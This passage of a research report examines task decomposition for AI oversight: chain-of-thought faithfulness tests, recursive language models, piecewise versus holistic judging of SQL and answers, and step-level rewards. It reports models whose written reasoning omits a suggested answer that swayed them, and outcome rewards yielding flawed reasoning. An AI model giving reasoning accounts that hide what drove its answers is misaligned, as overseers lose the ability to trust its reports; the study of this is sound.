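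| | Worked examples, no reasoning | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted error | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points of accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

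Writing subquestions in one context lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, or about five questions. Separating the contexts lowered it by 4.2 points, or about 50 questions, and left the model only slightly more accurate than with no written reasoning.

### Why isolation cost accuracy and gained faithfulness

The other rows of the table show faithfulness, or how well the model's stated reasoning reflects what actually led to its answer. Nobody can directly observe a model's real reasons, so the researchers used indirect tests.

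They cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer after one step out of six, the other five probably had little influence on it. A higher score in the table means the model needed more of its reasoning.

The researchers also had the model insert a mistake into one step and rewrite the steps after it. For example, if the changed reasoning gives 1994 as the year Paramore formed, a model that relies on it should answer that Paramore came first. With ordinary chain of thought, the model changed its answer less than 10% of the time.

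In the last test, the user's message included a wrong answer and said "I think" it was correct. Accuracy fell with every method, but the researchers never saw the model's reasoning mention the suggestion, so the reasoning left out something that had influenced the answer.

Factored decomposition protects against this because the calls that answer subquestions don't include the suggestion. Nothing in a subquestion about when Paramore formed favors either choice. The final call does include the suggestion, which probably explains much of the remaining drop in accuracy. Accuracy dropped most when the model answered subquestions without this isolation.

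Answering subquestions in isolation also removes useful information. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense alone, much like asking "When did they form?" without naming the band, and then repeated them after getting no useful answer. Relying more on the written steps can also lower accuracy. A model that writes a wrong date can still pick the right band if it mostly ignores its reasoning, but not if it relies on the date.

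### Reasoning models

The 2023 experiment used a single model, a close relative of Claude 1.3. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which write long chains of thought before answering. If these models' answers depend more on what they write, isolation could be less necessary.

The evidence is mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but that comparison tested only prompts that hinted at an answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether 16 frontier models needed the steps they wrote. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus needed fewer than 18% of their steps. Reasoning models generally depended on their steps more, and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 54% of them on school mathematics. But when Grok-4 judged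 whether a text was positive or negative, it needed only 1.4% of its steps in reasoning mode, a smaller share than without that mode.

Low figures on easy tasks are hard to interpret, because a model that can judge a sentence without reasoning steps doesn't need them. These findings also concern undivided reasoning, so they don't show how much answering subproblems separately would still add. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, from November 2026, still lists answering subproblems separately as one way to make reasoning more faithful.

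### Similar accuracy, different answers

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer picture of accuracy than earlier work. It tested nine models on 1,433 questions that each require several facts, with no access to documents or the web. Each question came with a division into subquestions that people had checked, so the models didn't have to divide it themselves. The table shows unweighted averages over the six question sets for five of the models.

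| Model | Whole question | All subquestions in one context | Each subquestion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 52% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 71% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73% | 73% | 69% |

Dividing the questions helped the weaker models a lot. Part of that gain may come from reasoning in steps rather than from the division, because the whole-question prompt asked for an answer without explicit steps. However, *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that subquestions also beat ordinary chain of thought on questions that combine facts from texts in different languages. The subquestions helped even when the model had known both facts but failed to combine them.

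GPT-5.1 was as accurate when given all the subquestions in one context as when given the whole question, and lost about four points when given each subquestion separately. Despite similar accuracy, the frontier models' answers to the whole and divided questions agreed only about 70% of the time. Since the questions were divided correctly, a model that had all the relevant facts and made no mistakes would have given the same answer both ways.

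Some of the disagreements came from shortcuts. A model would answer the whole question correctly but fail to supply the facts the answer depends on, perhaps because it had learned an association between the question and the answer. When the question is divided, the model needs those facts and can no longer reach the correct answer.

Even a division that has been checked can contain a mistake. In one of the printed examples, the question is which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The subquestions are about the founding members, their capitals, and the northernmost of those cities. The last answer is Berlin, but the answer to the original question should be a country. Anyone who saw that question could easily correct this, but the call that answers the last subquestion receives only a list of cities.

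When a model's answer changes after a question is split up, the disagreement is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. In 17 of 18 comparisons, it identified wrong answers better than asking the model whether it was sure. It is less useful for choosing which answer to trust, because both answers were wrong in 67% of the frontier models' disagreements. It also misses errors when the model gives the same wrong answer both times.

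### A model that divides its own input

In these experiments, the whole question always fitted easily into one context. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) studied inputs that may be far too long for one context. A recursive language model stores its input as a variable in a programming environment. The main model at first sees only the input's length and opening words. It then writes code that reads parts of the input, sends some of them to other model calls, and stores the replies in other variables. The variables work much like the pointers in Ought's workspaces.

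The researchers tested GPT-5 as the main model, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls.

| Task | GPT-5 reading directly | Code, no further calls | Code and one level of calls | Up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about large programs | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions about 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Classifying and counting items in a long list | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
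| Finding pairs of items that meet a condition | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The top two rows make dividing look more useful than it is. The 1,000 documents and some of the programs didn't fit into GPT-5's context, so the direct method could hardly succeed. Also, most of the improvement came from letting the model search the input with code, before it delegated anything to other calls.

The lists did fit, and delegation mattered for them. An item's category depends on its meaning, so a keyword search often gets it wrong. The task divides well because each item's category is independent of the others. Separate calls can classify a few items each, and a program can count the results exactly.

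More levels helped GPT-5 find pairs, but they hurt a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, on the counting task. Its score fell from 48 with one level of calls to 26 with two. It often wrote faulty code, and with two levels it did so in the lower calls as well. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) does prove that deep recursion lets a model with a small context carry out some computations that would otherwise need an exponentially larger context. Like the result about trees of workers and Turing machines, this doesn't show that a model will find a suitable program.

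*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated two of the tests with other models and 20 questions per condition. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on counting when it read the list directly, 60.0 with one level of calls and 55.0 with two. Wang's lists were at most half as long as the original ones, which made them easier to read directly. DeepSeek v3.2 appeared to improve from 0 to 42.1, but the 0 was due to answers in the wrong format.

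Wang also asked the models to find a "magic number" hidden in a long text. DeepSeek found it every time when it read the text directly, but only 70% of the time with two levels. In one failure it listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with those numbers of protons or neutrons are unusually stable. The requirement that the answer come from the text had been lost somewhere in the chain of calls.

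### Finding the first split

Zhang and colleagues found that varying the worked examples in GPT-5's instructions changed both how it first divided the counting task and its final score. Examples helped even if they came from an unrelated task. The model often recovered from a bad first split, but the first split still affected the result.

The clearest evidence comes from a set of long reasoning problems whose subproblems depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them directly and 50.6% as a recursive model. But its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. In chess it rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, possibly because code can keep track of a board.

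The researchers then added hints about how to divide the problems. Scores rose to 32.0% in mathematics and 46.0% in computer science, both above the direct scores. The model could evidently solve and combine enough of the parts, but it didn't divide the problems well without help. This fits the weak form of the factored cognition hypothesis, in which someone else may have to work out how to divide the problem. It counts against the strong form for this model on these problems.

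### Good parts and a wrong whole

Finding sensible subquestions isn't always the main difficulty. In *Rethinking Decomposition*, Liao, Gill and colleagues (2026) ran a small controlled study in which models turned ordinary questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. They wrote 100 questions about a database of American bridges and compared a single model call with a system that could write subquestions, write a query for each, and combine the queries into one.

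| Model | One call | System divides when it sees a need | System divides by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 80% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 79% | 73% |

None of the models became more accurate. With GPT-4.1 mini, dividing by default fixed five wrong answers but made six right answers wrong, and it took more than three times as long. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction, and these are old models. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did worse on a financial database, answering 20 of 32 questions correctly with one call and 16 or 17 with the divided system.

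Human reviewers judged 96.9% of 258 subquestions valid. A sensible division can still produce a wrong answer. One question asked for the 15 states with the most bridges and for each state's national rank by average bridge age. The system selected the 15 states and then ranked them against one another, so a state with the tenth-oldest bridges in the country might be ranked fourth. Selecting states and ranking them are both reasonable subtasks, but the ranking has to come first. The study doesn't count how many errors arose this way, since a valid subquestion can also receive a wrong query.

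*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example using addition. To add 1133 and 2244, one can add 11 and 22, add 33 and 44, and join the results to get 3377. For 1160 and 2245, the same rule joins 33 and 105 to get 33105, but the correct answer is 3405. Both smaller sums are correct, but the rule has no way to carry the 1.

Shin and colleagues separate the two sources of error. Let ε be the chance that at least one part has a wrong answer, ξ the chance that the rule would give a wrong result even from correct parts, and d the chance that the model gets the whole question wrong when it answers directly. The divided answer is certain to be more accurate on average if

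ε + ξ < d

It may also be more accurate in other cases, because errors can overlap or cancel out. The condition helps explain why strong models gain so little. GPT-4o got only 10% of the bridge questions wrong when asked directly, so even error rates of a few percent in answering the parts and a few percent in combining them would remove the advantage.

A faulty rule can still be useful for training. The researchers trained a small model on sums of up to seven digits, then had it label longer sums by joining shorter ones. When they kept every label, the model reached 33.5% accuracy on sums of 8 to 23 digits. When they discarded sums with a carry between blocks, it reached 93.7%. It could even add numbers with carries between blocks, perhaps because it had learned to carry within them. The joining rule would have been valid for only 23.3% of the test sums if used to answer them directly, so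 the model did better than the method used to train it, as the designers of iterated amplification had hoped. On realistic tasks, however, the researchers had no such simple way to recognise the bad labels.

### Four tasks in a row

A model may also solve several tasks separately but fail when given them together. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) tested this in November with RLM-27B, an open model that the researchers had trained to work recursively on single tasks. They picked 87 tasks on which it succeeded 97.5% of the time and drew random chains of four from them. The model had two attempts at each task and had to solve it to receive the next.

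If chaining made no difference, the model should have completed about 90% of the four-task chains, since 0.975⁴ ≈ 0.90. It completed 55.2%. The 90% estimate is slightly too high because the researchers chose tasks on which the model had already done well, and luck would have helped with some of them, but this can hardly explain a gap of 35 points. By default, the model worked through all four tasks in one growing context, which looked less and less like anything it had seen in training.

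One remedy is for the model to solve one task and pass the rest to a copy of itself with a fresh context. This helps only if the model can hand over the work and the copy can do it. A hint to hand over tasks lowered the success rate to 47.2%, but training on examples of such handovers raised it to 77.5%. The same training lowered the original model's success rate on chains from 19.3% to 9.9%. That model, Qwen3.8-27B, could solve only 57.7% of the single tasks.

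Training on short tasks also carried over to versions 2 to 64 times longer, and did so better when the model worked recursively than when it read everything at once. The model can divide a longer task in the same way, so each call still handles a piece of familiar size. The chains test less than this may suggest, because their four tasks are unrelated and the model doesn't have to reconcile the answers, as the official comparing two transit designs would.

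### Where dividing pays

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams across 260 configurations, giving both the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides into fairly separate pieces, teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. In a planning game where each move depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks.

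This matches the other experiments fairly well. Dividing helps most when the input is too long to read reliably and its parts are independent, as with classifying a long list, or when a weaker model knows the facts but fails to combine them. On short factual questions, strong models do about as well with division if the subquestions share a context, and slightly worse if they don't. Performance drops most when a step depends on information its worker cannot see, or when the model has to decide how to divide the task and chooses badly. Kim and colleagues' 45% is only a rough guide, since their statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in results.

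People would use iterated amplification on questions that the model answers badly by itself, where dividing could help most. But without an answer key, nobody can check whether ε + ξ is smaller than d. Developers could compare the divided answer with the direct one, as Madhwal and colleagues did. If the answers disagreed, they would know that at least one was wrong, but agreement would be weaker evidence that both were right.

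## Does judging the parts give the same verdict as judging the whole?

A judge can also check a finished answer piece by piece. In holistic judgment, the judge instead gives one verdict on the whole answer without first scoring its parts. Recursive reward modelling needs piecewise verdicts that are good enough to train on, even when the model produced its answer in one go.

### Estimating a number in pieces

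Decision researchers compared the two approaches long before language models existed, mostly on quantities they could look up. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half the students answered directly. The others estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the number of packs each owner used and the share of those packs that were colour film. The total can be calculated from these estimates.

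The researchers measured errors as factors, so an estimate five times too high or five times too low has an error of 5. Students who answered in pieces did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one. On a question about tobacco production, 64% of direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of estimates made in pieces. Answering in pieces helped most on the questions students knew least about.

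However, the researchers had chosen the pieces. In a side test, 11 students who divided two problems themselves did worse than 11 who received ready-made pieces, though the difference was not statistically significant.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that dividing can also do harm. They collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities from 280 people.

| Quantity | True value | Typical error factor, direct | Typical error factor, divided |
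|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
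| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Dividing the problem improved estimates of five of the six large numbers and worsened estimates of three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold improvement for large numbers, but their figure is the median difference between the two error factors. The median error factor fell from about 27 to about 8.5, closer to a threefold improvement. Dividing mainly prevented huge misses and did not make close estimates more common. Across all ten problems, 9.0% of divided estimates were within 10% of the truth, compared with 10.9% of direct ones.

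Estimates of large numbers probably benefit from being broken into parts because people have little feel for such numbers. The 1975 paper originally gave the number of postcards in a radio contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and other researchers cited the figure without noticing the error.

Dividing the question about Argentine immigrants went wrong for the opposite reason. One part was the population of the United States, so people had to derive a small number from a very large one. Their estimates of the parts varied as widely as their direct estimates, and the errors in the parts were not independent.

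When someone multiplies estimates, their errors multiply too, or add up on a logarithmic scale. Suppose two parts each have a typical log error of s, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. The typical log error of the product is then

s × √(2(1 + ρ))

If the errors are independent, this is about 1.41s, so dividing helps only if the error in each part is less than 71% of the error in a direct estimate. If the errors always go the same way, each part's error must be less than half of the direct estimate's error. For example, if two parts are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later handbook chapter, also warns that methods that multiply estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors.

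MacGregor and Armstrong therefore recommend dividing an estimate into parts only when people are unsure of the number, it probably has at least seven digits, and estimates based on the parts vary less from person to person than direct ones. One can check the last condition without knowing the true value, although people can agree closely and still be wrong.

The quality of a piece of work can't be looked up, so researchers often have to settle for measuring how well judgments agree. Cornelius and Lyness (1980), in *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses*, had 115 workers rate their own jobs. Combining separate ratings with a formula produced more agreement between workers than overall ratings did. But the overall ratings were just as stable over time and matched those of supervisors and job analysts just as well. *An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic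 Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (1997) likewise found that the benefit of dividing a judgment depends on how success is measured.

### Cutting a query into blocks

A database query, unlike most written work, has an exact rule for combining its parts. Zhang, Roy and Yang (2027), in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, use this property in DecoVal, a system from Duke University for checking whether a SQL query written by a language model answers a user's English question. There is usually no correct query to compare it with, and a wrong query can return plausible results.

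The paper's main example is Q17 from TPC-H, a standard set of test queries. Q17 computes the average yearly revenue from small orders of certain parts. An order is small if its quantity is less than 20% of the average quantity ordered for that part. DecoVal splits a query that computes this into four blocks.

| Block | What it should return | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | The parts with the right brand and container | Nothing from other blocks |
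| B2 | 20% of the average quantity for a given part | One part at a time, from B3 |
| B3 | Orders of those parts that are below the part's threshold | Parts from B1 and thresholds from B2 |
| B4 | The average yearly revenue, as in the original question | Orders from B3 |

Suppose the query leaves out the condition that ties the average to the part, and customers order a screw in quantities of 150, 140 and 10, and a motor in quantities of 6, 5 and 4. The correct thresholds are 20 for the screw and 1 for the motor, so only the order for 10 screws falls below its threshold. The faulty query uses 20% of the average over all six orders, which is 10.5, so it also includes every motor order. Someone reading the whole query sees a plausible threshold, but someone reading only B2 can see that it should return a value for a given part and doesn't take a part as input.

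A program splits the query into blocks, using only rules that preserve the query's results. Substituting the blocks back into one another produces a query that returns the same rows as the original, including duplicates, on every permitted database. A language model might silently repair or change the query while splitting it, and people would then be checking a different query.

The soundness proposition for DecoVal is that if every block is correct, the whole query is correct. A block counts as correct if it does what it should on every permitted database, assuming that its inputs are as described. The proposition holds under four conditions:

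- The blocks recompose to the original query.
- The description of each input matches the requirement for the block that produces it.
- Any further facts the judge may rely on, such as that no part appears twice in B1's output, follow from the rules of the database and the requirements for earlier blocks.
- The requirement for the last block is the original question.

The proof follows the blocks in order. If B1 and B2 are correct, B3 receives exactly the parts and thresholds that its judge assumed. If B3 is also correct, B4 receives the right orders, and so on. A wrong query must therefore contain at least one wrong block, so a judge who assesses every block correctly will never accept a wrong query.

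The reverse doesn't hold. A correct query can contain a block that fails its requirement, for example if one block lets duplicates through and a later block removes them. DecoVal would then reject a query that gives the right answer.

The program can guarantee that the query recomposes, but not that the question does. Language models write the requirements and input descriptions, which may be vague or wrong. If the requirement and the description for B3 both mentioned only "unusually small orders", judges could accept B3 and B4 without anyone checking that B3 compared each order with the right threshold.

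### Twenty students

The DecoVal researchers invited 218 students who had taken a database course, and 20 volunteered. Each volunteer judged one query whole and another in blocks. The researchers excluded two correct queries that had received too few judgments, leaving 34 judgments.

| | Whole query | In blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong queries rejected | 4 of 11 (36%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Correct queries accepted | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
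| Median time on wrong queries | 8 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Median time on correct queries | 16 minutes | 12 minutes |

In nine of the ten rejections, the student had also found the faulty block or a block that used its output.

The improvement is six more rejections of wrong queries. If all 22 judgments of wrong queries were independent, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the wrong queries contained only four different mistakes, so the result may not carry over to other mistakes. The perfect score on correct queries is even weaker evidence, because a judge who wrongly rejected 39% of them would accept six in a row about one time in 20.

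Students also spent longer on wrong queries when judging them in blocks, partly because they had to go through the remaining blocks after finding a mistake. And they received a written requirement for each block, which may have helped them understand the question. The study can't separate these effects from the benefit of judging smaller pieces.

### 305 queries and a model judge

Using models as judges allowed a larger test of 305 queries, 243 of which were wrong. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the model gave several judgments on a query, one rejection was enough to reject the query.

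| Method | Wrong queries rejected, of 243 | Correct queries rejected, of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole query, judged once | 61 | 6 |
| Whole query, judged once for every block DecoVal would use | 83 | 6 |
| Same number of blocks, cut at random permitted places | 95 | 9 |
| DecoVal | 97 | 8 |

DecoVal caught 36 more wrong queries than a single judgment of the whole. Judging the whole repeatedly caught 22 more than a single judgment, because each repeat is another chance to object, so only the other 14 can be credited to dividing the query. Random divisions did almost as well as DecoVal's carefully chosen ones. Even with DecoVal, the model failed to reject 146 wrong queries.

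DecoVal chooses its blocks by estimating how likely a judge is to be right about each one, based on features such as how many tables it joins. If F is that probability and mistakes are independent, splitting block b into b₁ and b₂ is worthwhile when

F(b₁) × F(b₂) > F(b) × e^μ

where μ is a small cost for the extra judgment. For example, if a judge is right about a block 70% of the time and would be right about each half 90% of the time, splitting raises the chance of getting both right to 81%. If the judge would be right about each half only 80% of the time, the chance falls to 64%.

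The best block size differed between models. With about eight blocks per query instead of one, each of the three models tested rejected 27 to 35 percentage points more of the wrong queries, but also accepted 29 to 35 points fewer of the correct ones. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average of the two success rates (rejecting wrong queries and accepting correct ones) changed by less than 3 points at any block size, so smaller blocks made these models more likely to reject queries but hardly better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did improve with smaller blocks, and did best with about four per query.

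This trade-off comes from the rule that every block must pass. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of good blocks, a correct query fails 11% of the time with four blocks and 22% with eight. Averaging separate ratings reduces random error, because the individual errors partly cancel. Going from four equally weighted ratings to 16 halves the random error if the ratings are independent. So an essay marked on the average of many criteria can be divided more finely than a query, as long as averaging is the right way to combine the criteria.

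GPT-5.6 Sol also caught 13 errors when judging whole queries that it missed when judging blocks. One of these queries kept rows that had no match in another table, which left blanks. A later step grouped the rows and turned each blank into an extra row of the result. The join and the grouping were in separate blocks, and each looked right alone. According to the soundness proposition, at least one block must have been wrong if the conditions held. Either the judge overlooked that error, or the description of the joined table did not make clear that blanks would matter.

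### Which text to divide

Without exact recomposition, a judge of an ordinary written answer has to decide what to divide. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave model judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked them to label the candidate as supported by the reference, partially supported or unsupported. They split the candidate into claims and looked for each one in the reference, split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the candidate, or judged the candidate as a whole against a list of criteria.

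One set of questions came from ASQA, where questions are ambiguous, so a full answer has to cover several readings. Half of the answers to be judged were copies of the reference answer, and the other half covered only part of it. Another set came from TruthfulQA, where the bad answers were mostly common misconceptions. The table shows how often each judge gave the right label.

| Judge | ASQA, answer split | ASQA, holistic | ASQA, reference split | TruthfulQA, answer split | TruthfulQA, holistic |
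|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | – | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 96.3% | 93.0% |

On ASQA, judging the answer as a whole was 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate than splitting it into parts. As with book summaries, checking the claims an answer makes can miss what it leaves out. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer, but 87% when it split the reference. In a smaller test, asking judges to consider completeness didn't close the gap.

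On TruthfulQA, a misconception usually appears as a claim that contradicts the reference, so checking claims one at a time works well. All four judges were slightly more accurate when they checked claims separately than when they judged the whole answer, and the difference was statistically significant for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash Lite.

These results depend on treating omissions as errors. Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers and disagreed with nine of the original labels, all on ASQA. For example, one answer gave the date on which the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution, while the reference also covered its passage. The original label was "partially supported", but Zhang considered the answer supported. With the new labels, splitting the answer beat holistic judging and splitting the reference came last, though the margins were only one or two answers. The change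 in order is still unsurprising, because splitting the reference is the best method for finding omissions and so does badly when they don't count as errors.

The test also favoured splitting the reference, because that method looks for missing items and the incomplete answers contained only half of the benchmark's listed answers. When models wrote their own full answers to 50 ASQA questions, the same method flagged most of them as incomplete. Some probably were incomplete, since nobody had checked them. The method also requires a reference, which nobody has for a task beyond human scale.

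### Listing the evidence and weighing it

A judge can have all the relevant pieces and still combine them badly. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied this with claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset that includes the evidence for each claim. Model judges could label a claim supported, refuted or conflicting, or answer that there wasn't enough evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. The dataset's label is "conflicting", but a panel of three models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

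On 150 claims with this label, four newer models chose a side between 21% and 48% of the time. Xu then asked each model to list the evidence for and against a claim, and gave it that list when asking for a verdict.

With the list, three of the four models chose a side on conflicting claims less often. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate fell from 29% to 18%, or 17 fewer mistakes, but the share of one-sided claims it called conflicting rose from 9% to 20%, or 11 more mistakes. The open model gpt-oss-120b improved from 48% to 39% without calling more one-sided claims conflicting. GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them it had listed evidence for the other side.

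Results were worse when a fixed rule made the final decision instead of the model. Xu tested a rule that divided each claim into subclaims and derived a verdict from the evidence on each. On claims with a clear verdict, accuracy fell from 78% for the panel to 39% for the rule, because the rule didn't weight subclaims by importance. Suppose the claim is that a minister resigned on Tuesday over a bribe, but the minister resigned on Monday. A person would probably treat the day as a detail, but the rule gives it the same weight as the bribe.

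Some of the models' one-sided verdicts may be defensible, because a judge can list an opposing item and reasonably decide it is minor. The dataset's labels are also uncertain. Two people who relabelled 20 claims gave the same label to only ten, and they never both labelled the same claim as conflicting.

### Why an essay is harder to divide than a query

Verdicts on the parts can determine the verdict on the whole only if any two works with the same part verdicts deserve the same overall verdict. Suppose one transit design scores 10 out of 10 for speed and 2 for access to stations, while another scores 6 for both. Their averages are equal, but the second design is probably better because fast trains are of little use to people who can't reach them. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen call judgments like this "configural", unlike judgments where people can weigh each factor separately and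 add up the results.

A known interaction between two scores can be built into the formula that combines them. Multiplying the scores, for instance, gives 20 for the first design and 36 for the second. Interactions that the scores don't reflect are harder to handle. If the second section of an essay defines poverty by income and the fifth relies on figures for spending, both sections may still deserve full marks. An essay without this flaw could receive the same marks, so no formula that combines the marks can tell the two essays apart. The experts in Ought's claim trees met a similar problem when every subclaim looked reasonable but the subclaims together didn't establish the main claim.

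An essay, like a query, can be cut into parts and rejoined without changing the text. A block of a query affects the rest only through the table it returns, so the next judge needs only an accurate description of that table. A paragraph, however, can affect the rest of an essay through the terms it defines, the expectations it creates and what it leads the reader to take for granted. A description that covered all this might have to be nearly as long as the paragraph.

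One remedy is to add subtasks that look for interactions. A 20-paragraph essay has 190 pairs of paragraphs and 1,140 groups of three, so someone has to choose which to check. Another remedy is to judge the whole as well. When the DecoVal researchers rejected a query if GPT-5.6 Sol objected to either the blocks or the whole, they rejected 110 wrong queries instead of 97, with at most two more false rejections. This second remedy works only while the judge can take in the whole, which nobody can do for a task beyond human scale.

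## Can each subtask be given its own reward?

A model might take 100 steps to write a program that fails its tests because of one bad step. If the test result is the only reward, training makes all 100 steps less likely, including the 99 good ones. One score at the end of a long task doesn't show which parts earned it, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Separate rewards for the subtasks would help if those rewards were reliable and if doing the subtasks well led to doing the whole task well.

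### One score per attempt

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an influential reasoning model with one score per attempt. The model makes 16 attempts at each question. A program gives each attempt a reward, r, for a correct final answer and for following the required format. It then compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

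Training makes every word of an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If all 16 attempts follow the format but only one has the right answer, A is about 3.9 for that attempt and about −0.26 for each of the others. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the question.

Good steps do eventually earn more reward on average than bad ones, because they appear more often in successful attempts, but this can take a lot of data. Suppose an early choice raises the chance of success from 10% to 11%. It takes about 7,500 attempts with each option before the expected difference in success rates is twice its standard error. A reviewer who understood the choice might be able to judge it after seeing it once.

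Researchers have proposed many ways to improve how a final reward is spread over a long task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of work up to July 2026, includes 56 core methods. In *Self-Credit* (2026), for example, the model summarises its work as it goes and cites the turns that mattered most. Training compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts and gives some of them extra credit based on the comparison. This method beat the strongest earlier methods tested on search and research questions. But it still needs a verdict on the whole task, which nobody can supply when the task is beyond human scale.

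### Labelling the steps

Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a solution, while outcome supervision scores only the result. One problem in Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), *Let's Verify Step by Step*, asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. A model might write this flawed solution:

1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
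2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14.
3. So 5x − 6x = 14.
4. So x = 14.

Step 3 should have −14 on the right, and step 4 drops another minus sign. The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer of 14 is correct. Outcome supervision would reward this solution as if it were perfect, but someone checking the steps would stop at the error in step 3.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision, using grade-school math problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a correct answer came with at least one wrong step. In each row below, a reward model helped choose the final answer from 96 attempts.

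| How the model learned | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Final answers were about equally good with either kind of feedback, but training directly on final answers produced much more faulty reasoning. The exact figures are uncertain because raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. In the first row, the rate is 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough.

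The third row is surprising because that reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, yet Uesato and colleagues found that its scores agreed better with people's step labels. Perhaps it is easier to learn to recognize correct arithmetic than to predict which mistakes will cancel out. They warned that the finding might not hold for other kinds of problem.

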